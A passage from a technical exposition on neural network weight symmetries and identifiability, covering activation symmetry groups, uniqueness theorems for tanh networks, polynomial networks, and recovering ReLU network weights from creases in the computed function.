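f(Qz) = g(‖Qz‖)Qz = Q g(‖z‖)z = Qf(z).

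So applying Q before the activation gives the same result as applying it after, even though f is nonlinear. *Quiver neural networks* (2022) proves the converse for activations that multiply the vector by a number that depends on the vector. If such a function commutes with all rotations and reflections, it is radial. The paper uses this in a method for compressing networks without changing what they compute. In a deep radial network, each hidden layer has an independent rotation, as *Universal approximation and model compression for radial neural networks* (2021) also describes.

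Suppose f(Az) = Bf(z), where f(z) = g(‖z‖)z, g is continuous and never zero, and the layer has at least two units. Then Bz must be parallel to Az for every z, so B = cA for some number c, and the condition becomes g(‖Az‖) = c g(‖z‖). If A stretches some directions more than others, it sends vectors of equal length to vectors of different lengths, and g must take the same value at all those lengths. Since this holds for every starting length, g is constant and f is linear. So if f is nonlinear, A must be a rotation or reflection, possibly times an overall scale. For a typical choice such as g(r) = tanh(r)/r, that scale must be 1.

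*Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) uses this freedom to diagonalize weight matrices. A weight matrix W between two radial activations has a singular value decomposition W = USVᵀ. Merging Vᵀ into the layer before and U into the layer after leaves only the diagonal matrix S between the activations, without changing the function the network computes. Each unit on one side then connects to a single unit on the other. Doing this to every other layer of a deep network removes close to half of its weights. The same operation on a ReLU network would change its function, because U and V are almost never permutations.

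Elementwise activations allow a few rotations. ReLU allows reordering three units in a cycle, which is a rotation by 120 degrees. Tanh allows sending (z₁, z₂) to (−z₂, z₁), which is a quarter turn. But neither activation allows a continuous range of rotations starting from the identity.

This limits networks designed to handle rotations of their input. Pacini and colleagues consider networks in which rotating the input changes every layer's activations by an exact linear map. As the input turns gradually, this map must also vary gradually, and it must return to its starting value after a full turn. With an elementwise activation, the allowed matrices make this possible only if the activations don't change at all. Such a network can recognize an object in any orientation, but its hidden layers can't represent that orientation. It therefore can't perform tasks such as segmentation, where the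 output should turn with the input.

The restriction to networks built this way is less severe than it sounds. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti et al., 2026) proves that if a network as a whole respects a symmetry of its inputs, each layer must respect it too, through the group of that layer's activation. The theorem assumes that, after inactive and redundant units are removed, the network's function determines its weights up to these groups. For example, if a tanh network satisfies this assumption and gives the same output for an image and its mirror image, then mirroring the image can only reorder the active hidden units and flip some of their signs. The network may have learned this from data, without anyone building it into the layers.

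### The rays along the neuron axes

The positive half of each hidden unit's axis is a ray from the origin. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the ReLU group consists of exactly the invertible matrices that map this set of n rays to itself.

A positive scale maps each ray to itself and a permutation exchanges the rays, so any product of the two preserves the set. Conversely, if A maps the set to itself, then it sends the coordinate vector of each unit j to a positive multiple of the coordinate vector of some unit i. Because A is invertible, different units go to different rays, so A is a permutation times a positive diagonal matrix.

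The theorem also shows that the group alone determines the neuron axes. If every matrix in the ReLU group maps a finite set of rays to itself, then each ray in the set lies along a neuron axis, in the positive or negative direction. Suppose instead that the set contained a ray through a vector v with two nonzero coordinates, v_i and v_j. The group includes the matrices that multiply only the i-th coordinate by a positive number t, and these send v to a different ray for each t. The set would have to contain all of these rays, so it couldn't be finite.

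This test depends on the scales in ReLU's group. The groups of GELU and tanh are finite, so they can move any ray to only finitely many places, and every ray belongs to a finite set that the group preserves. The test therefore doesn't single out the neuron axes for these activations. With GELU, for example, every permutation preserves the ray through (1, 1, …, 1), which is not a neuron axis. These groups still leave less freedom than ReLU's, since each unit is fixed up to its order and possibly its sign.

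The theorem concerns directions in the activation space, not what those directions represent, so Godfrey and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test how interpretable single units are.

### What happens when a ReLU layer is rotated

Rotating the vector z before a ReLU can destroy information as well as change its coordinates. In the example network, the inputs (0, −2) and (0, −4) produce z = (−4, 2) and z = (−8, 4), and the outputs are 4 and 8. If we rotate z by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, using the matrix with rows (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2, the two vectors become (−6, −2)/√2 and (−12, −4)/√2. Every entry is negative, so ReLU maps both vectors to (0, 0), and no later layer, linear or not, can produce different outputs for the two inputs.

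Godfrey and colleagues looked for this effect by multiplying one layer's weights and biases by a matrix A, freezing the network up to that layer, and retraining the rest. They used convolutional networks that classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes. The counterpart of a hidden unit in a convolutional layer is a channel, which applies the same weights at every position in the image, so A acted on the channels.

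The matrix A was either a random element of the ReLU group, with positive scales drawn from a lognormal distribution, or a random orthogonal matrix. The researchers measured the rotation penalty, which is the loss of validation accuracy that remained after retraining, in ten trials with different random seeds. They left out batch normalization, which most of their other networks used, to match the theory more closely.

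The penalties were significantly smaller for the ReLU group. Even for that group, training had to find the weights that undo A, because the later layers were initially adapted to the old activations.

The comparison is fairly good, because both kinds of matrix scramble the activations that the later layers were trained on. But it doesn't distinguish lost information from slower retraining. A useful control would be the same network without activation functions, where the later layers could undo either kind of matrix. Godfrey and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity test, and it is convincing for that purpose.

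### Flips that the next bias can absorb

The table lists a sign flip for tanh but not for the sigmoid s, although tanh is a rescaled and shifted sigmoid: tanh(x) = 2s(2x) − 1. The sigmoid satisfies s(−x) = 1 − s(x), so flipping the sign of its input negates its output and adds 1. The definition excludes this sign flip because it requires B to be a matrix, which cannot add a constant, even though the next layer's bias could.

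For a sigmoid unit with outgoing weight v, the identity gives

v s(z) = v − v s(−z).

So one can negate the unit's incoming weights and bias, negate its outgoing weight v, and add the original v to the next layer's bias. If the example network used sigmoids, flipping unit 1 would change its incoming weights from (1, 2) to (−1, −2) and its outgoing weight from 1 to −1, and would require adding 1 to the output. The network has no output bias, so this flip is a symmetry only if one is added.

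We can include such cases by relaxing the condition to σ(Az) = Bσ(z) + d, where d is a constant vector. Differentiating removes d, so the argument that A must be PD still holds. Only the one-variable equation changes, to σ(λx) = μσ(x) + d. For the sigmoid, this allows λ = 1 and λ = −1, so a sigmoid layer followed by a bias has the same symmetries as a tanh layer.

A less obvious flip affects ReLU, GELU, SiLU and softplus, which is ln(1 + eˣ). Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, point out that each of these is the sum of an even function and a linear one. ReLU(x), for example, is |x|/2 + x/2. All four satisfy

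σ(−x) = σ(x) − x.

Flipping a unit therefore leaves behind a linear term, which a bias can't absorb, though other units in the layer sometimes can. For example, if three ReLU units have incoming weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), no biases, and outgoing weights of 1, flipping all three leaves linear terms that sum to x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ + x₂) = 0, so the function doesn't change. At (1, −3), the total is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 before the flip and 0 + 3 + 0 = 3 after it.

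In this example, A is minus the identity, which isn't in the ReLU group. A change in the group has to work for any weights, and this one works only because these particular weights cancel. Theiss and colleagues sort activations by the structure behind these flips. They call functions like ReLU and GELU even-linear, and they call functions like tanh and the sigmoid constant-odd because each is a constant plus an odd function.

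### Near-symmetries

An exact definition of the symmetry group excludes a transformation whether its error is tiny or large. GELU and ReLU are nearly equal far from zero, so positive scaling is almost a symmetry of GELU there. For example, GELU(10) and 2 × GELU(5) differ by about 0.000003. The approximation is poor closer to zero, where GELU(2) is 1.95 but 2 × GELU(1) is 1.68.

Godfrey and colleagues measured how far GELU is, on average, from commuting with scaling on typical inputs. They took the input X to be a standard normal variable because inputs to activation functions are roughly standard normal, especially with batch normalization. For a range of scales λ, they used 100,000 samples to estimate the root-mean-square difference between GELU(λX) and λGELU(X). For large λ, this difference is about 0.127λ.

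That figure should be compared with the size of the output. For large λ, GELU(λX) is close to λReLU(X), whose root-mean-square size is about 0.71λ, so the error is about 18% of the output. For a doubling, their formula gives an error of about 0.18, or 13% of the output. A GELU unit is therefore far from having a free scale at ordinary input sizes, though one with mostly large inputs could come close.

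In practice, "order only" can mean different things for GELU and for the sigmoid. Two GELU networks that differ by a modest rescaling of some units, with outgoing weights adjusted to match, compute slightly different functions. They are therefore unrelated under the exact group, but someone comparing trained networks would probably want to treat them as related.

### Residual connections and batch normalization

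Layers joined by a residual connection have to share one matrix A because the connection adds an activation vector x to the output r(x) of a branch made of several later layers. Changing coordinates by A on x and by A′ on the branch's output turns the sum into Ax + A′r(x). This is the old sum in new coordinates only if it equals C(x + r(x)) for a single matrix C, which in general requires A = A′ = C.

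If A swaps units 1 and 2 of x but the branch's output keeps its old order, the addition combines the old unit 2 with the branch's unit 1. So x and the branch's output must use the same order and, for ReLU, the same scales. Ten linked ReLU layers of 64 units therefore share one order and 64 scales, instead of ten orders and 640 scales.

The shared matrix must also be compatible with every operation it passes through, so if a ReLU acts on each branch's output before the addition, the matrix must belong to ReLU's symmetry group. A transformer's residual stream doesn't have this restriction because each branch ends in a linear map.

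Layers inside a branch keep their own symmetry groups, because the next layer in the branch can undo the change before the addition. For example, if a transformer's feed-forward block uses GELU, its hidden units can be reordered independently of those in every other block.

A network cannot be divided inside a branch into an earlier part and a later part related by one matrix. The network's state at such a point consists of the branch's activations and the vector x that bypasses them, and the two change by different matrices. If an experiment joins the first part of one network to the last part of another inside a branch, correcting only the branch's activations leaves x in the wrong coordinates.

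Batch normalization adds the freedom to multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive number without changing any other weight. It shifts and scales the unit's input to have mean 0 and variance 1 across a batch of examples, which cancels the factor, and then applies a learned gain and offset. With ReLU, one can also multiply the gain and offset by a positive number and divide the outgoing weights by the same number, so each unit has two independent positive scales. GELU allows no rescaling by itself, but a GELU unit with batch normalization still gains the free scale on its incoming weights.

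## Proving the list complete for tanh and other smooth activations

The groups found so far may not connect all the weights that compute the same function. Squaring units, whose group allows only reordering and nonzero scales, show how much a group can miss. If the two hidden units of the example network square their inputs, the output is

(x₁ + 2x₂)² + 2(3x₁ − x₂)² = 19x₁² − 8x₁x₂ + 6x₂².

But the right side also equals 6(x₂ − ⅔x₁)² + (49/3)x₁². A network with incoming weights (−⅔, 1) and (1, 0) and outgoing weights 6 and 49/3 therefore computes the same function, and no reordering or rescaling turns the original network into this one. There is a continuous range of such alternatives, because the six weights determine only three coefficients. That leaves three dimensions of freedom, and rescaling the two neurons accounts for only two.

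A unit is identifiable only if no weights outside the orbit give the same function, and this must be proved. Robert Hecht-Nielsen began the search for weight symmetries in 1990 and posed this uniqueness problem, as Fefferman and Markel note in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (1993).

Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, described the group of weight symmetries for tanh networks. The group has 2ʰh! members for h hidden units, so ten units give 3,715,891,200 equivalent weight settings. All the copies of an optimal setting lie on one sphere around the origin, because reordering and sign flips don't change the sum of squared weights. A search for good weights can stay inside a wedge or cone that fills only a tiny fraction of weight space, since that region contains weights for every function the network can compute.

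Chen and her coauthors also showed that reorderings and sign flips generate every analytic transformation (roughly, one given by power series) of the whole weight space that always leaves the network's function unchanged. This doesn't settle whether two particular weight settings that compute the same function must be related by reorderings and sign flips.

### One hidden layer

Héctor Sussmann settled the case of a single tanh layer in 1992. The network computes

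f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁·x + c₁) + … + a_h tanh(b_h·x + c_h),

where unit i has incoming weights b_i, bias c_i and outgoing weight a_i. Farrugia-Roberts, in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023), restates the theorem with four conditions. Every outgoing weight is nonzero, every unit has at least one nonzero incoming weight, no two units have the same incoming weights and bias, and no two have exactly opposite ones. A network that meets all four is irreducible. If two irreducible networks compute the same function, they have the same number of hidden units and differ only in the order and signs of those units. A network that fails a condition is reducible, and a smaller network could do its job.

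The example network with tanh units meets the conditions, so exactly 2² × 2! = 8 settings of a two-unit network compute its function. These eight settings are all different because, as *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) proves, only the identity transformation leaves an irreducible setting unchanged.

To see why the theorem holds, we subtract one irreducible network from another that computes the same function. The result is a constant plus a weighted sum of tanh terms, and it equals zero for every input. We then merge any terms whose incoming weights and biases agree up to sign. A unit can merge with at most one unit of the other network, because no two units of the same network agree up to sign. We assume that the merged terms are linearly independent, in the sense that a weighted sum of them is constant only if every coefficient is zero. A unit without a partner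 would then have an outgoing weight of zero, which the conditions forbid. So every unit has a partner with the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight, up to one common sign.

The independence follows from the behavior of tanh at complex inputs, numbers of the form u + iv with i² = −1. Tanh has poles, points where it becomes infinite, at ±iπ/2, ±3iπ/2 and so on. For a network with one input, tanh(bx + c) has its poles on the vertical line with real part −c/b, at heights that are odd multiples of π/(2|b|). The unit with the largest |b| has its lowest pole above the real axis at height π/(2|b|). Another unit can have a pole at the same point only if it has the same |b| and the same c/b, which would make the two units equal or opposite. If no two units are equal or opposite, nothing can cancel this pole, so the sum isn't constant. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and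 Neural Network Identifiability*, give an argument of this kind. With several inputs, the same argument works along almost any straight line through the origin.

In the example, the poles also determine the weights. With x₂ = 0, the output is tanh(x₁) + 2 tanh(3x₁). The lowest pole above the real axis is at iπ/6, so some unit has a first incoming weight of 3, up to sign. Near that pole the output grows like ⅔ divided by x₁ − iπ/6. The ⅔ is the outgoing weight divided by the incoming one, so the outgoing weight is 2. Subtracting 2 tanh(3x₁) leaves tanh(x₁), with both weights equal to 1. With x₁ = 0, the same steps give an incoming weight of 2 with outgoing weight 1, and an incoming weight of −1 with outgoing weight 2. Matching the outgoing weights recovers the two units, (1, 2) and (3, −1), up to their order and signs.

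### Other activations and recurrent networks

Apart from the sign flips, the only property of tanh that Sussmann's argument uses is linear independence. In *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, Albertini and Sontag turn this into a condition on the activation, called the independence property. An activation σ has this property if the constant function 1 and the functions σ(b₁x + c₁), …, σ(b_n x + c_n) are linearly independent whenever every b_i is nonzero and no two pairs (b_i, c_i) are equal or opposite. The proof above works unchanged for any odd activation with this property.

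Their theorem concerns recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state s from one time step to the next. The new state is σ(As + Bu), where u is the current input, and the output is Cs. If σ is odd and has the independence property, only reordering and sign flips of the state preserve the network's behavior, provided two conditions hold. The rows of B must be nonzero, with no two equal or opposite. The network must also be observable, meaning that for any two different starting states, some sequence of inputs produces different outputs. Observability is necessary because without it, some pair of different starting states produces the same outputs for every input sequence, and under the condition on B no reordering or sign flip relates them. An earlier paper by the same pair, *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993), covers continuous-time feedback networks.

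Kůrková and Kainen (1994), in *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks*, characterized which weight settings compute the same function in networks with one hidden layer and quite general activations. Zhao and colleagues describe these activations as asymptotically constant, which includes tanh and the sigmoid but not ReLU or GELU. Helmke and Williamson (1992), in *Rational Parametrizations of Neural Networks*, described single-layer networks by rational functions (ratios of polynomials). This proved uniqueness for almost any analytic activation, but only for networks with one input and one output.

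### Reading the layers of a deep network

In a deep network, units in later layers don't receive the input directly, and linear independence within one layer is not enough to prove the list complete. Fefferman and Markel announced a uniqueness theorem for tanh networks of any depth, and Fefferman published the full proof in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994). If two networks meet the theorem's conditions and have the same output for every input, they have the same depth and layer widths, and their weights agree up to the order and signs of the hidden units.

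The conditions are stricter than Sussmann's. All weights and biases must be nonzero, and the biases within a layer must have different absolute values. If the next layer has D units, the ratio of the weights from one unit to any two of them must not equal a fraction p/q, where p and q are integers and q is between 1 and 100D².

The proof needs to vary only one input t and track one output. The poles of a first-layer unit are evenly spaced along a line. As t approaches one of these poles, t₀, the input to a second-layer unit behaves like A/(t − t₀) for some number A. This input grows without limit and passes through infinitely many poles of tanh, so the second-layer unit has infinitely many poles crowded around t₀. Infinitely many third-layer poles crowd around each of those in the same way.

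This makes it possible to count the layers from the output alone, using a sequence of sets. The first set contains all the singularities of the output, and each later set contains the points where the previous set accumulates. The number of nonempty sets is the number of layers that apply tanh. The last nonempty set contains the poles of the first layer, and their spacing and position give that layer's weights and biases up to sign.

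The proof then handles the later layers one at a time. For example, tanh(2 tanh(t)) has poles that cluster around t₀ = iπ/2. The values of 1/(t − t₀) at these poles approach an even spacing of π/2. With a weight w in place of 2, the spacing would be π/|w|, so it determines the weight up to sign. A layer with several units produces several such sequences of poles around the same point, one for each unit.

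The condition on ratios is needed to tell these sequences apart. For example, the odd and even integers together look the same as a single sequence of all the integers. Similarly, in the example network with x₂ = 0, every pole of tanh(x₁) is also a pole of tanh(3x₁), so the second unit can't be detected from the positions of the poles alone, although it can be detected from their strengths.

Together, Fefferman's conditions exclude only a set of measure zero, but every 32-bit network with a layer of at least 410 units violates them because computers store weights with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, a nonzero weight is a whole number below 2²⁴ times a power of two. The ratio of any two such weights, in one order or the other, is therefore a fraction with a denominator below 2²⁴, or about 16.78 million. In a layer with 410 units, 100D² is 16.81 million, which exceeds that bound.

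### Identities of the activation

Fefferman and Markel remarked that it would be interesting to find minimal conditions. Vlačić and Bölcskei did this for tanh by starting from the identities that an activation satisfies. An affine symmetry of σ is an identity of the form

α₁σ(β₁t + γ₁) + … + α_nσ(β_nt + γ_n) = constant, for every t,

in which no smaller set of the terms satisfies an identity of its own. For tanh, the identity tanh(t) + tanh(−t) = 0 allows a unit to be exchanged for its negative. Sussmann had shown that tanh has no others, apart from the trivial one in which a term cancels itself.

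Other activations have stranger identities. The clipped ReLU, ρ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), satisfies

ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1).

One can therefore replace a unit with two units, each with double the incoming weights and half the outgoing weight. Repeating this on one of the new units gives three units, then four, and so on, without changing the function. So for this activation, the function does not even determine the number of units.

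Vlačić and Bölcskei's main theorem states that, once any redundant units are removed, such replacements produce every network with the same function if and only if no irreducible network with at least one unit computes zero for every input. A network is irreducible if no identity can remove a unit from it. Subtraction again connects this condition to uniqueness, since subtracting two different networks with the same function gives a network that computes zero.

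They prove that tanh meets this condition by extending the pole argument to any depth. Their theorem allows zero biases, missing connections, connections that skip layers, and weights in any ratio. Every unit must have a path to the output, and no two units may have the same incoming connections with equal or exactly opposite weights and biases. Under these conditions, the function determines every hidden unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, up to order and sign. This resolves the problem Fefferman left open, and it covers ordinary stored weights.

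ReLU fails the condition because ReLU(ReLU(t)) − ReLU(t) is a two-layer network that always computes zero. GELU fails it even with one layer. The earlier example of three units that can be flipped together also works with GELU. Subtracting the flipped network from the original gives six units that together compute zero, but no identity of the allowed kind removes any of them. Vlačić and Bölcskei mention identities with a linear right-hand side, such as GELU(t) − GELU(−t) = t, but exclude them from their theory. Shahverdi and colleagues reviewed the proofs for deep fully connected networks in January 2026 and listed sigmoidal functions, tanh and certain polynomials as the smooth activations. GELU's group, which allows only reordering, therefore lacks the guarantee of completeness that tanh's has.

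### Exact and approximate knowledge

All of these theorems assume exact knowledge of the function at every input. Because tanh networks are analytic, exact knowledge on any small open region is enough to determine the function everywhere. Vlačić and Bölcskei point out that requiring two networks to agree only on a finite training sample can leave more freedom in the weights than requiring them to agree everywhere, but never less. Their theorem also gives no procedure for finding the weights. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) gives a partial result for finite samples, covering fully connected tanh networks of any depth. It proves that if the weights satisfy a rank condition, which almost all do, then evaluations at suitable sample points identify them up to order and sign.

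Even then, very different weights can give nearly the same function. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, constructed activations for which the function determines all the weights up to the order of the units, as long as no two units in a layer have identical incoming weights and biases and every unit is connected on both sides. Such activations exist within any distance ε of the clipped ReLU, for which the function does not determine the weights in this way. With an activation that close, replacing a unit whose outgoing weight is 1 by two units, as above, changes its contribution by at most 2ε. The two networks still compute different functions, but for small enough ε no practical measurement could distinguish them.

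### Redundant units

Farrugia-Roberts works out what happens in a single tanh layer when Sussmann's conditions fail. Add a third unit to the example network, and write d for the output bias and c₃ for the new unit's bias. Each way of failing leaves something different free:

| Third unit | What can vary | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weight 0 | Its incoming weights and bias | Its outgoing weight |
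| Incoming weights (0, 0) | c₃, a₃ and d | d + a₃ tanh(c₃) |
| Incoming weights (1, 2), bias 0 | a₁ and a₃ | a₁ + a₃ |
| Incoming weights (−1, −2), bias 0 | a₁ and a₃ | a₁ − a₃ |

These freedoms can be combined to let one unit take over another's role. Suppose the third unit is unused, with all its weights at zero. Because its outgoing weight is zero, we can change its incoming weights to (1, 2), matching unit 1's, without affecting the output. We can then gradually shift the outgoing weight from unit 1 to unit 3, and finally move unit 1's incoming weights to zero. Unit 3 now does what unit 1 did, and the network's function stayed the same throughout. The equivalent settings of an irreducible network are isolated points, but Farrugia-Roberts proves that in a reducible network any two equivalent settings are connected by a path of straight segments that preserves the function. Seven segments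 are enough if half the units could compute the function.

Farrugia-Roberts's description of all the equivalent settings implies that each contains at least one unit with incoming weights (1, 2) and bias 0, up to sign. It is therefore still a fact about the function that some unit computes tanh(x₁ + 2x₂), up to sign, although the function doesn't determine which unit does so or how many do. Other units may correspond to nothing in the function. For example, two spare units could both have incoming weights (5, 7) and the same bias, with outgoing weights of 10 and −10. Each would respond strongly to the input, and deleting either one alone would have a large effect on the output, but together they contribute nothing.

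Reducible settings have measure zero, so random weights are almost never reducible. But trained weights aren't random, and Farrugia-Roberts argues that training may favor reducible settings because they amount to simpler networks.

### Polynomial activations

The squaring network at the start of this section failed because its one output gave too little information. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, work out how much is enough for units that compute xʳ. For a network without biases that has d₀ inputs, d₁ hidden units and d₂ outputs, with at least two inputs and two hidden units, it suffices that

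r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₁, d₂)) / (min(d₀, d₁) − 1).

Then, for almost all weights, the function determines each hidden unit's weights up to order and a nonzero scale. The example has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, so the bound is r ≥ 3, and cubing units are identifiable but squaring units are not. Adding a second output lowers the bound to 2, because the same hidden units must then produce two polynomials, and a change that preserves one generally alters the other.

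For deep networks, Usevich and colleagues prove a weaker property called finite identifiability, which means that only finitely many weight settings give the same function, not counting those related by reordering and rescaling. A deep network has this property if every pair of consecutive layers has it when the pair's number of inputs is set to the smallest width up to that point. Networks whose layers never get wider have it with squaring units if each layer before the output has at least two units, except that a network with a single output needs a power of at least three in its last hidden layer. For any widths of at least two, it is enough that the power in each hidden layer is at least one less than twice the layer's width without biases, or one more than twice the width with them.

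With two inputs and no biases, every squaring unit in the first layer computes a linear combination of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². Any four such units are therefore linearly dependent, so the outgoing weights of a layer with more than three units are not unique.

At least for special weights, there can be several answers. Usevich and colleagues give two networks with two squaring layers that both compute (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². The first hidden layer computes x₁² and x₂² in one network, and (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)² in the other. Each pair of consecutive layers is unique on its own, but the whole network isn't. They conjecture that for almost all weights there is only one answer.

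*Learning on a Razor's Edge* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn, 2025) studies activations that are sufficiently generic polynomials instead of single powers, and *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (2026) treats polynomial networks with residual connections. Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn, like Usevich and colleagues, hope to extend their results to other activations by approximating them with polynomials. This needs care because uniqueness can fail for an activation even when it holds for activations arbitrarily close to it, as with the clipped ReLU.

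## Proving the list complete for ReLU networks

The uniqueness proofs for tanh recover the weights from the poles of an analytic function. ReLU has no poles, but its kink at zero can serve the same purpose. A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, so the input space splits into regions within which the function's gradient (its slope in each input direction) is constant. The gradient can change only where some unit switches on or off. A unit's activation boundary, where the input to its ReLU is zero, therefore usually appears in the function as a crease.

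### What a crease reveals about a unit

The two activation boundaries of the example network are the lines x₁ + 2x₂ = 0 and 3x₁ − x₂ = 0. The gradient is (7, 0) where both units are on, (1, 2) where only unit 1 is on, (6, −2) where only unit 2 is on, and (0, 0) where both are off. Switching on unit 1 always adds (1, 2) to the gradient, and switching on unit 2 always adds (6, −2). Each change is the unit's incoming weights times its outgoing weight.

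Suppose we know the function but not the weights. The position of a crease gives the unit's incoming weights and bias up to a common factor, since x₁ + 2x₂ = 0 and 3x₁ + 6x₂ = 0 are the same line. The sharpness of the crease gives the outgoing weight. If we cross the crease at a right angle, the slope increases by a‖w‖, where a is the outgoing weight and ‖w‖ is the length of the incoming weights. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) derives this formula, which gives the same value in either direction. Here the increases are √5 and 2√10. These are the outgoing weights if we rescale both units so that their incoming weights have length 1. Any other positive length would also work, because ReLU allows positive rescaling.

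You can't tell from a crease which side its unit is active on, because a ReLU unit and its flipped version differ by a linear function, which has no crease. You have to determine the orientation from the rest of the function. In the example, the gradient is zero where x₁ + 2x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂ are both negative. Flipping unit 1 would make the gradient there −(1, 2), flipping unit 2 would make it −(6, −2), and flipping both would make it −(7, 0), so only the original orientations fit.

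Flipping a set of units subtracts the sum of their terms a(w·x + b) from the output. Adjusting the output bias can cancel the constant part, so the function can stay unchanged exactly when the vectors aw of the flipped units sum to zero. The earlier example of three ReLU units flipped together meets this condition. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives a three-unit version with biases, in which the flip also changes the output bias from −6 to −10.

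### The theorem for one hidden layer

Such cancellations are exceptional. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu proved a uniqueness theorem for one hidden layer in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks* (2020). According to the summary in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023), if two networks compute the same function on all inputs and both satisfy a condition on their weights, they differ only by reordering and positive scaling. This version doesn't exclude an equivalent network that violates the condition.

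Ramakrishnan's theorem places conditions on only one of the two networks:

- Every outgoing weight is nonzero.
- No two units have the same boundary.
- If we multiply each vector aw by 1, −1 or 0, and not all of them by 0, their sum is not zero.

Any network with the same function and the same number of hidden units is then a reordered and positively rescaled copy. Each condition fails only on a set of measure zero, so the theorem covers almost all weights. It also holds for networks with several outputs. The last condition is stricter than necessary, since only sums without minus signs correspond to a flip. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) violates it, but its weights are still unique up to order and scale.

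As in the tanh proof, we subtract one network from the other. The difference is zero everywhere, so it has no creases. Only another unit with the same boundary can cancel a unit's crease, and no two units in the first network share a boundary. Each of its units must therefore match a unit in the second network, and since the two networks have equally many units, the pairing is one-to-one. Paired units have the same boundary and the same change in slope, so they agree up to positive scale and orientation. The last condition rules out flips.

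Ramakrishnan also classifies the additional freedom that can arise when the conditions fail. Some of it comes from redundant units, such as those with an outgoing weight of zero, and the rest comes from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

These results assume that we know the function everywhere. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying a network with one hidden layer from a bounded set of inputs. Some creases may lie outside such a set.

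### Why boundaries bend in deeper networks

In a deeper network, the boundaries of later units are usually bent. Let h₁ and h₂ be the activations of the example's two units, and add a second hidden layer in which one unit receives h₁ + 2h₂ − 7. Its boundary consists of the points where the original network's output is 7, such as (1, 1). It has three straight pieces:

| First-layer units that are on | Piece of the boundary | Gradient of the second-layer unit's input |
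|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | x₁ + 2x₂ = 7, with x₁ below 1 | (1, 2) |
| Both | x₁ = 1, with x₂ between −½ and 3 | (7, 0) |
| Unit 2 | 6x₁ − 2x₂ = 7, with x₁ below 1 | (6, −2) |

The boundary bends at (1, 3), where it crosses unit 2's boundary, and at (1, −½), where it crosses unit 1's. A boundary is perpendicular to the gradient of its unit's input, and this gradient changes when a first-layer unit switches on. At (1, 3), the gradient changes from (1, 2) to (7, 0). The difference, (6, −2), is unit 2's incoming weights multiplied by 2, the weight that connects the two units. Unit 2's boundary runs straight through the crossing because that unit's input doesn't depend on the second layer.

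This gives a way to assign units to layers. If two boundaries cross and only one bends, the unit whose boundary bends is in the later layer. If neither bends, both units are in the same layer. Rolnick and Körding (2019) prove in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that, for almost all networks in which every part of every boundary is visible in the output, a boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer.

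The bends also determine the weights between layers. The creases alone give the directions of the three gradients in the table but not their lengths. The gradient is q(1, 2) on the upper piece and p(1, 0) on the middle piece, with p and q unknown. Their difference must be a multiple of unit 2's incoming weights, (3, −1), so p = 7q. The middle gradient minus the upper one is then 2q(3, −1), so the connecting weight is 2q. The same calculation at the other bend gives a weight of q from unit 1, so the second-layer unit's incoming weights are (q, 2q). The size of q is the unit's free scale, and its sign is the unit's orientation, which is still unknown.

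The first layer's orientation is now determined. On the upper piece, the gradient is parallel to (1, 2) and has no contribution from unit 2, so unit 2 must be off there. In the same way, the bends in each hidden layer's boundaries determine the orientation of the layer before it. The last hidden layer has no hidden layer after it, so flips like the one in Ramakrishnan's example remain possible there.

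Rolnick and Körding's main theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks of any depth. It assumes that every part of every boundary is visible in the output and that the boundaries of any two connected units cross. Under these assumptions, and outside a set of measure zero, the creases determine the number of layers, their widths, and all the hidden weights and biases up to order and positive scale. The visibility assumption fails if, for example, a whole layer is off for some inputs, because the output is constant there and shows no creases from earlier layers. Stock and Gribonval note that the theorem doesn't describe its measure-zero exceptions explicitly. Ramakrishnan's three-unit network must be one of them, since it meets both assumptions but isn't unique.

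Rolnick and Körding also tested whether the weights can be recovered from the function in practice. In small networks, both trained and untrained, they recovered the first layer's weights very accurately, but sometimes could not recover a small fraction of the second layer's weights. They expect the approach to extend to residual connections with slight changes, but not to pooling layers, which create creases of their own.

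For special weights, the function a network computes may not even determine its number of layers. ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) has two hidden layers and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has one, but both compute the clipped ReLU. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) uses a similar pair to prove that exchanges within single layers can't account for all equivalent ReLU networks. Grillo and Montúfar give three networks that compute the same two-input function, which has three creases that meet at a point. In each network, a different crease comes from the first layer and the other two come from the second.

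### Which architectures have identifiable weights

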